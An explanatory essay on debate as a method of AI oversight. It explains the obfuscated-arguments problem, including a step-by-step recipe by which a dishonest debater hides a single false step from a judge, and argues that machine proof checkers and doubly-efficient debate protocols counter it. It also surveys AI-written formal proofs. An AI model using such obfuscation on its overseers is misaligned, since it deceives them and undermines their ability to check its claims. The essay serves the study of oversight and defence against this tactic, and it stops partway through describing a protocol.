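# The obfuscated arguments problem when the judge is a machine verifier

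## How an argument can be known to be wrong when nobody can find the flaw

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for different answers to a question, and a judge with far less time or ability picks the winner. The hope is that true answers are easier to defend than false ones, so that training the systems to win debates also trains them to give true answers. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this hope fails in an important class of cases. A dishonest debater, who argues for a false answer, can often produce an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument that both debaters know is wrong although neither can find the faulty step.

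The judges in that work were people, but a judge can also be a program that checks formal arguments by fixed rules. AI systems now write formal proofs tens of thousands of lines long for such programs to check. Whether the problem also arises when the judge is a program depends on exactly what goes wrong when the judge is human.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) started from a limit on how people train AI systems. A person can demonstrate a task or rate a system's attempts at it, but some answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but it could also invent one, so the first system needs a chance to reply. That reply may also be flawed. If the exchange continues until all that remains is something the person can settle, the result is a debate.

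Both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum. The two debaters can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go. After training, a user can ask for an answer without running a debate.

Irving and his co-authors illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either place is a tree of claims, objections and replies, possibly far too large to read, and the debate follows a single path down it. That path is evidence about the whole tree because an opponent helped to choose it, and a capable opponent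 would have chosen a weaker branch if there were one.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

For a more exact example of the descent, suppose the question is how many primes there are below $2^{1000}$. One debater, Alice, states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half by subtraction. Splitting a claim into subclaims whose answers settle it is called decomposition. If Alice's total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and her opponent Bob names that half. Alice then splits it again. After a thousand halvings a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge can thus settle a question about more numbers than anyone could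 list, using only some subtraction and one quick test. If Alice told the truth throughout, every count is correct and Bob has no wrong half to name.

### What the theory assumes about the debaters

To find out how far the method could reach in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. With one debater and no opponent, such a judge can handle the problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of data that lets a program confirm the answer quickly. An opponent extends the reach. Write $H$ for the judge, $q$ for the question and $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ for the statements the debaters make in turn. The debater arguing for "yes" can force a win exactly when

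$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1,$$

that is, when there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on, until the judge accepts. A standard theorem of complexity theory allows every problem in PSPACE to take this form with a polynomial number of turns. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. So for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under which best play leads to the right answer.

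Such a result is worth having if debate is sound, meaning that false claims win with at most a small, stated probability, and complete, meaning that an honest debater with a true claim can win. Debate has both properties here, provided that the debaters play perfectly, but the theorem puts no limit on the computing power they may use. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted. The best counting method that the 2018 paper cites would take about $2^{500}$ steps for this range, which is more than any computer could carry out. Irving and his co-authors offered their complexity results as analogies and did not expect trainable systems to solve all of PSPACE. They hoped that strong debaters would have enough insight into their own arguments to pick the right branch.

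### The 2020 experiments

Barnes and Christiano tested the game with people in every role. The debaters knew a good deal of physics. The judges were paid online workers, selected because they answered all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The gap between debaters and judge stood in for the gap between a future AI system and its overseer. The debaters played to win, on deceptively simple problems such as what happens to the water level when icebergs with different things inside them melt, and the researchers changed the rules whenever dishonesty was a winning strategy.

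It paid often at first. In free-form exchanges a dishonest debater could dodge a criticism, or pretend that it had been about something else. Barnes gave the podcaster Daniel Filan an example in a 2021 interview: one debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one place and the ice together with its air bubble in another. Structured rounds helped, in which each side lists its claims and the debate then continues on just one of them. So did cross-examination, in which a debater may question a saved copy of the opponent that has not seen how the debate went on and so cannot adjust its meaning to suit. (Human debaters have no saved copies, and a teammate who had read only the earlier part stood in.)

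One repair to the debate rules deals with cases where, for example, two physicists each claim the other has made a mistake and a lay judge can't tell which dispute to pursue. The debaters do know, so the repair lets them choose, but each choice deducts a little from the debater's score. A debater who has spotted a real error loses points a few times before reaching it, then wins and gets them back, while one with nothing to find just loses them. The mechanism therefore works only when the debaters know where the error is.

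As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for the wrong answer to every physics question under study. The early branches of the argument tree gave no hint of which side contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it short of checking every node.

Honest arguments looked similar to obfuscated ones when the researchers drew partial trees for true answers. One tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. At the leaves, where the judge has to decide, the debaters disagreed at most over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which the two researchers thought was probably too much to ask. In a tree for a problem with three icebergs, only one branch had reached a leaf after more than 20 nodes.

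Small disagreements about individual steps can produce a complete disagreement about the conclusion. If an argument needs 17 independent steps to hold, and each is 96% likely, the chance that all of them hold is about one half. A lay judge therefore has to reliably distinguish a step that is certain from one that is 96% likely, in a subject chosen because the judge does not know it well.

### A recipe for hiding the flaw

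Barnes and Christiano also wrote down how to make these arguments. The debater needs an answer to defend but does not need to know whether it is true.

1. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure the subclaim has enough substance that, if it is false and one may nevertheless assume it, it can support the answer.
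3. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would bring up.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and then defend each of these in the same way.

After many rounds, either the debater is defending something true, or the debater has collected false but reasonable-sounding claims from which almost anything follows. At the opening step, an opponent who is certain that the answer is wrong still sees a 50% chance that the error is in the subclaim and a 50% chance that it is in the inference drawn from it, so the opponent doesn't know which to attack. The same problem recurs one level down.

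The recipe also works in pure logic, without relying on the vagueness of ordinary language. Let $F$ be the false conclusion, and let $A$ be a proposition that the debaters think is as likely true as false. The dishonest debater asserts $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$ ("if $A$, then $F$"), which together imply $F$. Exactly one of the two assertions is false. If $A$ is true, the implication is false, because $F$ is false. If $A$ is false, the implication is true, and the error is in asserting $A$.

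The same trick then splits any assertion $X$. Choose a fresh proposition $B$, again a toss-up, and assert both $B \Rightarrow X$ and $(B \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$. If $X$ is true, both assertions are true. If $X$ is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether $B$ is true. Each round therefore doubles the number of assertions but keeps exactly one false. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 assertions, one of them false, and all look equally suspect to the debaters.

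The logical construction proves that the structure exists, but there is weaker evidence that debaters can produce natural-sounding instances at will on any topic. Barnes told Filan that she and her colleagues had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had made a number of such arguments, looked them over and judged that a person could get good at it with practice. In mechanics she could sometimes sense that something was off, for instance when an argument avoided the usual shortcut through energy, but in quantum physics she would have had no such sense. Irving and others had pointed out the underlying weakness years earlier, namely that the best play in a debate can be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose, in plain English, without it looking like a trick.

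### What the judge sees

Near the end of such a debate, the judge has a long argument whose author claims that the chance of an error is low enough to trust it. The opponent insists that it contains an error but cannot say where. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the author is honest and the opponent is bluffing, but almost every step will also be correct if the author is dishonest and the opponent is right.

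No fixed policy lets the judge reliably decide the case when an opponent suspects an error but cannot exhibit it. If the judge rules against every such opponent, obfuscated arguments win and the protocol loses soundness. Letting a sincere-sounding suspicion count sacrifices completeness, because a dishonest debater can voice the same suspicion about any long true argument. The judge can't use length to tell the two kinds of argument apart, since honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Asking whether the argument matches the debater's actual reasons for believing the answer doesn't reliably separate them either, because experts often believe things through trained intuition, and an honest expert who has to convince a layperson must also construct an argument that differs from how they reached the belief.

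The honest debater has one remaining option, which is to try to persuade the judge that the opponent could easily find any error in this particular argument. The opponent's failure to find one would then be evidence that the argument is sound. Sometimes the debater can show that an error would be easy to find, but in other cases the debater knows this only from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to convey in a debate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can vouch only for what they could verify with that power, which is much less than the 2018 theorem had suggested.

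### Factoring as an illustration

Arithmetic gives a clear example of knowing that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that 91 is prime. A number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which for 91 is a little over 9.5. So the debater claims that 91 has no prime factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. If both claims were true, 91 would be prime. The first is true, but the second is false because 7 × 13 = 91.

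Anyone can find the false half in seconds when the number is 91, but Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a number of 2,048 binary digits (617 decimal digits) that is the product of two very large primes. Quick tests show that such a number is composite without revealing a factor, so the honest debater knows that the claim of primality is false. The dishonest debater picks a dividing point $X$ such that, as far as either debater can tell, the smallest factor is as likely to lie below it as above, and claims that there is no prime factor on either side. One of these claims must be false. If the honest debater could always tell which, they could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range that contains the smallest factor. This would take about 1,024 halvings, since that factor is below $2^{1024}$.

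The illustration works only if factoring is hard, an assumption that two results in the autumn of 2026 weakened for smaller numbers. In September Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors and factored an 896-bit challenge number. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) still put RSA-2048 beyond the reach of classical (non-quantum) computers. In November Google DeepMind's AI agents made attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper, but keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

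Factoring has advanced more in theory than in practice. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, proved that a method that makes no random choices can find the smallest prime factor of every number $N$ in $N^{o(1)}$ steps, which is fewer than any fixed positive power of $N$ once $N$ is large enough. The best earlier guarantee was roughly $N^{1/5}$. The proof takes its main tool from AI-written proofs, less than a day old at the time, that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain hard problems in NP must take. Google's research system Cogentic proved a bound for a randomized method, of the same type as the bound practitioners had long assumed for their best algorithm. The Chinese reporter 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, points out that a constant in the new formula is 105, compared with about 1.92 for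 the practical algorithm, so the new method is no faster on real machines. Neither new bound is close to polynomial time.

A scare about encryption in general followed. On 2 December three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptographic systems in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The one discovery whose details were public by then concerns lattice problems, a different foundation for encryption, and the attack needs a quantum computer. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, had also heard rumours of something worse, which he could neither trace nor entirely dismiss. The experts Geller (2026) consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

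The working belief in early December 2026, based on known methods and not on a proof, is that nobody can factor a well-chosen 2,048-bit number on an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer would overturn that belief, but the obfuscated arguments problem would remain, because constructing such an argument only requires some question that the debaters cannot answer. Barnes and Christiano regard the factoring case as a simplified picture that would probably not cause problems in a real debate. The honest side can give a fairly short proof that its test for compositeness works, and a judge can see that finding an error in a short proof is far easier than finding a factor of an enormous number. Their physics arguments had no such difference in difficulty for a judge to see.

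### Why spot checks do not help

A judge with limited time might check steps at random. Suppose an argument has a million steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check 100. The chance that the wrong step is among them is 1 in 10,000, and an even chance of hitting it would take half a million checks. Finding no error in the sample is also weak evidence that the argument is flawless. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to have no flaws or exactly one, seeing 100 correct steps should raise the probability that it is flawless from 50% to about 50.0025%.

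The flaw is hard to find because it is rare. If one step in ten were wrong, 100 random checks would miss every error only about once in 38,000 tries. A dishonest debater therefore has an incentive to choose arguments that a single wrong step can invalidate, and the logical version of the recipe produces such arguments.

### When the judge is a program

A machine verifier is a program that judges by fixed, written rules. Irving and colleagues had a simple one in mind when they compared debate to Go, where the rules determine the score whatever the players argue. In mathematics, the equivalent is a proof checker such as the kernel, or core, of the software Lean, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its rules.

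When the judge is a machine verifier, the odds that a spot check will find the flaw matter much less, because the program can read the whole argument. The factoring proof that Rousseau published runs to about 35,000 lines. An AI system wrote it, its human authors did not read it, and Lean checked all of it. A person who wants to rely on the result needs to read only the 13 lines that state what the proof establishes. An opponent's claim that there must be a mistake somewhere in the rest doesn't affect Lean's check. Barnes and Christiano had noticed that a judge with enough computing power to check every step could skip the debate and have both sides write out their arguments in full. But the checker they imagined was a machine-learning model trained to imitate a human reader, and it could be wrong wherever that reader would be.

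Before a proof checker such as Lean could check the physics debates, someone would have to write down in formal language what an iceberg is, whether the air bubble belongs to it, and which laws govern floating and melting. Lean could then confirm that a water level follows from those statements, but it would have to rely on a measurement, a database or a person's judgement for whether they describe the icebergs in the question. In complexity theory, an oracle is a source of answers that one can query but whose workings one cannot inspect. If a step rests on an oracle's answer, a proof checker can verify only that the answer was used correctly.

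## A checker that reads every step removes the problem

A formal proof can settle some disputes without an oracle, such as whether a number is prime or whether a theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics. It can often settle whether a program will ever overwrite memory that it should leave alone. For such disputes, the simplest answer to the obfuscated arguments problem is to have the judge read every step. A debater must prove every part of a claim, and a machine verifier checks the proof line by line. The opponent no longer has to find flaws, because the verifier rejects any argument that contains one.

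### How a proof checker works

A formal proof is a sequence of statements in a language with an exact grammar. Each statement must be an axiom or follow from earlier statements by one of a fixed list of rules. The proof checker HOL Light, for example, has only ten rules and three axioms (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*). One of the rules takes the theorems $s = t$ and $t = u$ and returns the theorem $s = u$. One of the axioms is that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.

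At this level of detail even simple arithmetic takes many steps, so people and AI systems use software that fills the steps in for them. That software is large and may contain mistakes, but they can only make an attempted proof fail, not produce a false theorem. In HOL Light, only one component, the kernel, can create an object of the type "theorem", and it does so only by applying the ten rules. The kernel is just a few hundred lines of code. Specialists have examined it closely, and there is a formal proof that it is correct. Lean works the same way. People, search programs or AI systems may write the proof, and a kernel then checks the finished proof.

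Checking a proof takes far less computing time than finding one. The kernel handles each step once, so checking time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. HOL Light takes about five hours to run the human-written scripts for the main part of the Kepler proof, because the scripts also search for steps. With the steps already recorded, it takes about forty minutes. The number of steps can still be very large. The same proof relies on nearly a thousand inequalities between real numbers, and verifying them took about 5,000 processor hours because HOL Light carries out every multiplication as a series of logical steps.

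### Why hiding the flaw stops working

After 20 rounds, the logical recipe for an obfuscated argument produces 1,048,576 assertions, exactly one of which is false. In an ordinary debate, the honest side has to identify the false one. A proof checker instead requires a proof of every assertion, and a false assertion has no proof if the axioms and rules are sound. The debater making the argument therefore cannot complete it, even if neither side ever learns which assertion is false.

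The dishonest debater is worse off than this count suggests. The recipe relies on propositions that neither debater knows to be true or false. That shared ignorance protects the argument when the judge is human, but a debater who doesn't know whether a proposition is true has no proof to give a machine verifier, even if the proposition is true.

In the smaller example, the dishonest debater claimed that 91 is prime because it has no prime factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. The first half is easy to prove, because dividing 91 by 2, 3 or 5 leaves a remainder of 1 each time. The second half cannot be proved, because dividing 91 by 7 leaves no remainder. With a number the size of RSA-2048, neither debater could carry out the divisions, but the dishonest debater would still have to prove that neither range contains a factor. The debater cannot do this and loses, even though nobody has found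 a factor.

The honest debater, meanwhile, can prove that 91 is composite without mentioning 7 or 13. Fermat's little theorem says that if $p$ is prime and does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $p$. If 91 were prime, $2^{90}$ would therefore leave remainder 1. Since $2^{12} = 4096 = 45 \times 91 + 1$, the number $2^{12}$ leaves remainder 1, and so

$$2^{90} = (2^{12})^7 \times 2^6 \equiv 1^7 \times 64 = 64 \pmod{91},$$

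where the sign $\equiv$ means that both sides leave the same remainder on division by 91. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime.

The base 2 and this short calculation together form a certificate that 91 is composite. Base 3 does not work, because $3^6 = 729 = 8 \times 91 + 1$, so $3^{90}$ leaves remainder 1, which doesn't show whether 91 is prime or composite. A few composite numbers, of which 561 is the smallest, pass the test for every base that shares no factor with them, and these need a slightly stronger version of the test. For a number of 2,048 binary digits, the calculation takes about 2,000 squarings, each followed by a division, and a computer finishes it in a fraction of a second. The honest debater can submit the base, the calculation and a formal proof of Fermat's little theorem.

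A truthful claim that a number is prime needs a different certificate. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce one for $N = 474{,}397{,}531$. It consists of the prime factors of $N - 1$, which is $2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 251^3$, and a base $a = 46{,}305{,}020$. The checker confirms that $a^{N-1}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $N$, and that $a^{(N-1)/p}$ does not for any of the four primes $p$. The powers of $a$ must then run through $N - 1$ different remainders before they repeat, which can happen only if $N$ is prime. When the user asked why anyone should believe that last step, the model wrote the underlying theorems in Lean. A debater who says that 91 is prime can't produce such a certificate, because it requires a base whose powers modulo 91 repeat only after 90 steps, and the powers of every base repeat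 after at most 12.

### What changes when the checker is exact

The checker that Barnes and Christiano imagined in 2020, a model that imitates a human reader, would sometimes be wrong. If it judged 99.9% of steps correctly, it would object to about a thousand steps in a flawless argument of 1,048,576 steps. Honest arguments of this length would almost never win if a single objection were enough to reject them. But if the judge tolerated a thousand objections, one more for a real flaw would not stand out. The model's mistakes also wouldn't be random, because a debater trained to win would learn which false steps the model tends to accept and place the flaw in one of them.

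An exact checker has no such error rate. It applies the same rules to the last step as to the first, and persuasive wording has no effect on it. The guarantee covers only the formal statement as written, and it holds only as far as the program is free of bugs. One such bug, since repaired, let Lean pass a bogus proof in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

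### The Kepler conjecture

Long before anyone proposed AI debate, mathematicians had met a milder form of the problem in proofs too long for any reader to vouch for. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more of space than the pyramid stacking grocers use for oranges, which fills $\pi/\sqrt{18}$ of it, or about 74%. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof that combined a long text with computer calculations whose code and data took up three gigabytes.

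The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof. In 2002 their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain it was sound but could not check every line of the code. An editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify it. They had checked many individual assertions in detail and found them all essentially correct, but, as with spot checks on an obfuscated argument, there could still be a single fatal error elsewhere. The journal published the proof without full certification, and the complete version appeared only in 2006.

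Hales had by then started Flyspeck, a project to replace the referees with proof checkers. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi finished it on 10 August 2014. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales says the formal proof is about half a million lines long and took about 20 work-years. At least three separate groups have rerun all the checks. A rerun of the inequalities alone took 9,370 processor hours on different machines and gave identical results.

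The referees' remaining doubt had some basis. Hales and colleagues report that the team corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant error in the technically hardest part of the proof. There the original argument had treated certain regions as simple polygons without fully justifying it, and *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* supplies the missing reasoning. Flyspeck's checkers verified a version of the proof that Hales had rebuilt around a different way of dividing up space, rather than the 1998 proof itself. That is enough for a judge who wants to know whether the conjecture is true, since any valid proof would establish it.

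Flyspeck also has one step that no program has checked. The team used the proof checker HOL Light for most of the work and another, Isabelle, for a classification of graphs. A person translated the statement of that classification from Isabelle into HOL Light, which accepts the translation as an unproved assumption. Hales calls this hand translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project".

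### The classification of finite simple groups

The classification of finite simple groups is a much larger case. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and simple groups are the basic pieces into which every finite group breaks down. The classification lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein declared it complete in 1983, but one important gap remained until 2004, when mathematicians closed it with another 1,221 pages, as 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) recounts.

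Formalizing all this looked out of reach for people. In a late 2024 post in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, one user called the idea "hopeless" because of the length, but thought AI might soon manage it. On 26 October 2026, Axiom Math released a complete formal proof. The company's staff had directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project drew on 715 papers and books and that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

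Most of the mistakes this work exposed in the published proof were minor: misprints, wrong entries in tables, missing hypotheses. Axiom counts 34 places where the formal proof had to depart from the literature in more noteworthy ways. The most substantial departure concerns the unbalanced group theorem, a technical result that helps show that the list is complete. Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. The theorem itself is true, and Axiom supplied a new proof.

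For forty years, a sceptic could have been right that those 15,000 pages contained an error without being able to point to it. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in the same position, except that in this case the conclusion was true. A proof checker applies the same test whether the conclusion is true or false. Lean would not accept the 1986 argument, and it accepted the theorem once someone provided an argument that worked.

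More recent mathematics gives a little evidence in the same direction. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that OpenAI has since retracted three because of a sign error, and that none of the three came with Lean code. A sign error in a proof is the kind of mistake a checker rejects, but three retractions are too few to measure a difference in reliability, and some of the Lean code covers only part of its paper.

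### The case for building AI safety on proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) and Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), argue for proof as a basis of AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification (the formal statement to be proved), and a verifier that provides a checkable proof that the AI system satisfies the specification in that model.

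Proofs are attractive mainly because they require no trust in whoever wrote them. Greater ability helps a dishonest debater build more convincing obfuscated arguments in an ordinary debate, but it can't help them get a false statement past a sound proof checker, because no proof of that statement exists. An overseer can therefore use a proof from a system that might be trying to deceive them, provided that they understand the statement it proves. Bowers and Ludäscher apply this reasoning to AI answers in general. They argue that a model's account of its own reasoning often doesn't match what the model did, so users should instead rely on evidence that an outside tool or expert can check.

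If this argument is right, the method should also become more practical as AI improves, because the skills a system would need to write a million plausible steps are close to those it needs to write a million valid ones. Whether overseers can require valid steps in practice depends on how much work formal proofs take.

### What formal proofs cost

The obvious objection to requiring machine-checked proofs used to be the labor involved. Flyspeck took about 20 work-years, and Hales and colleagues describe it as roughly similar in size and complexity to the project behind seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) that is one of the best-known pieces of formally verified software. Formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups, took 15 people six years, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes)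 Prove It* notes that even experts find such proofs slow and error-prone to write. When proofs take this much work, a society can produce a few landmark ones, but it can't ask for one every time an AI system makes an important claim.

The effort needed to formalize long proofs fell sharply in 2026. 韩 describes an AI workflow called FormaTheoria, which a team based at Tsinghua University used from January to August to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem and three later results that build on it. In early September a member of the team still thought a formalization of the full classification was a very long way off, but Axiom published one less than eight weeks later.

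The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is a more detailed example of such a project. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a gap in an earlier version and the repair took a year. Mathematicians expected the formal version to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents running the company's model Claude finished it in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens, the word fragments a model writes.

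The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps all the statements and their dependencies, so that an agent can work on one statement without holding the rest in memory. This is the kind of decomposition debaters use, continued until every subclaim has a proof.

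Some of the subclaims the agents wrote were false. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's plan depended on a false claim about the coefficients of certain series, and the second agent gave up the plan. Such mistakes wasted time but could not affect the result, because the checker would not have accepted a proof of a false statement. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, but they finished it that evening.

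According to Anthropic, people occasionally suggested priorities but left the mathematics to the agents, and the only Lean they supplied was a single line stating the theorem. The final proof uses 29,511 intermediate theorems, and two independent checkers confirmed it.

| Formal proof | Who wrote it | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | An international team of people | About 20 work-years | About 0.5 million |
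| Feit–Thompson theorem and three later results | FormaTheoria, an AI workflow | About 7 months | About 1 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of Claude agents | 11 days | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens of AI agents under Axiom's staff | 24 days | 43.1 million |

Line counts are a poor measure of how much mathematics a proof contains, so the times are more informative. The Kepler proof uses a different language, and about 2.5 million of the lines for Fermat's Last Theorem are generated boilerplate. Not every project needs a large laboratory's resources. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

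Checking such proofs has become a considerable job in itself. Buzzard writes on Xena that his machine quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof. He could confirm that it compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Such a machine is expensive for one mathematician, but an organisation deciding whether to rely on an advanced AI system could easily afford it.

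The projects in the table all started from a human proof, which a debate about a new question would not have. The factoring theorem that Rousseau published in 2026 shows that AI systems can also produce formal proofs of new results, and Anthropic reports that many of Claude's recent results were formalized in Lean while the proofs were still in progress. The Fermat proof and the classification did not verify any software, so they do not directly show how much work a project like seL4 would take today. But they make it hard to argue from the 20 work-years of an earlier project that formal proof takes too much work in general.

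### True claims that the checker refuses

A proof checker still lacks completeness, because it rejects a true claim if nobody can supply a proof, however good the other reasons for believing it are. Mathematicians accepted Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, but a judge that admitted only complete formal proofs would have rejected it until August 2026. The same judge would have rejected Kepler's conjecture for 403 years after he wrote it down in 1611. Gödel showed in 1931 that some true statements have no proof within a given set of axioms. In practice, the more common obstacles are that every known proof is too long to write out, or that nobody has found one.

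A judge who reads a complete proof has no use for an opponent. That leaves a game with a single debater, which can settle only problems in NP, whereas a debate between two can settle any problem in PSPACE. In the prime-counting example, the full tree has more leaves than anyone could write down, so if the judge demands a proof for every leaf, Alice cannot win with the correct count unless somebody discovers a far shorter proof of it.

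In some settings, refusal is a sensible default. If an operator lets an AI system take only actions that the system can prove harmless, a missing proof leads to a lost opportunity rather than an accident. This works as long as doing nothing is safe and the operator can tolerate the lost opportunities while competitors accept weaker evidence.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that explicit arguments could establish most of the conclusions that matter. They thought experts are justified in being 90% confident in far more claims than they could support, in a reasonable time, with a written argument whose every step a layperson could check. They made this judgement in 2020, when people wrote such arguments by hand. An AI system that writes millions of valid lines in a few days removes much of the difficulty when length is the only obstacle. It helps much less when an expert's confidence comes from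 having seen many similar cases, because no axiom implies that the next case will resemble them.

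## Checking a long argument without reading all of it

Reading every step of the longest formal proofs takes a large computer, and many judges have far less capacity. A human expert can make only so many careful judgements in a day, and a program on a blockchain incurs a fee for each instruction. Such a judge can still rely on an argument it has not read in full, but only if a well-informed rival of the author helps or the argument is written in a special format.

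### An opponent names one step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers tasks that a person could check by following a long list of instructions, such as whether every passage of a contract does what the client wants. Suppose the check takes $T$ steps, which is too many for the judge. A transcript records the result of each step, and each result depends on a few earlier entries. The paper's simplest protocol has three moves.

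1. Alice, who claims that the answer is "yes", writes out the whole transcript.
2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries, carries out that one step, and rules for Alice if the result matches hers.

If Alice is honest, every entry is right and Bob loses no matter which one he names. If the true answer is "no", at least one entry in her transcript does not follow from the earlier ones, because correct steps from the correct input would have led to "no". Bob finds that entry by running the check himself.

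Unlike in the 2018 theorem, an honest debater here does little more work than the check requires, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge queries the oracle at most once, however long the contract is. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the debaters' work is feasible and the judge's is far smaller.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count exactly how many bits the judge reads when the computation is a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate. The judge reads that gate's number, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit of $s$ gates, this is $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or 23 bits for a million gates. The count covers only the judge's reading, because the debaters in this model have unlimited computing power.

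Alice cannot win this game with an obfuscated argument, because each entry in a transcript comes from a fixed rule applied to earlier entries, and Bob can apply the same rule. The protocol restricts Alice to claims whose argument is short enough for Bob to go through in full and could have been checked step by step by a patient person. No such transcript is known for the number of primes below $2^{1000}$, and the 2023 paper leaves open whether any protocol can give the honest side an efficient strategy for claims like this.

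### When the same question gets different answers

Two people who read the same clause of a contract may disagree about it. To allow for this, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also consider an oracle that answers "yes" to a given question only with some probability. Bob can then no longer compare Alice's transcript with his own, because two honest runs may differ. Their second protocol therefore has the debaters build one transcript together. At each step:

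1. Alice states the probability $p$ that the next entry is 1.
2. Alice and Bob each contribute a number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole part, so the result is random if either of them chose at random without knowing the other's number.
3. The entry becomes 1 if the result is at most $p$, and 0 otherwise.
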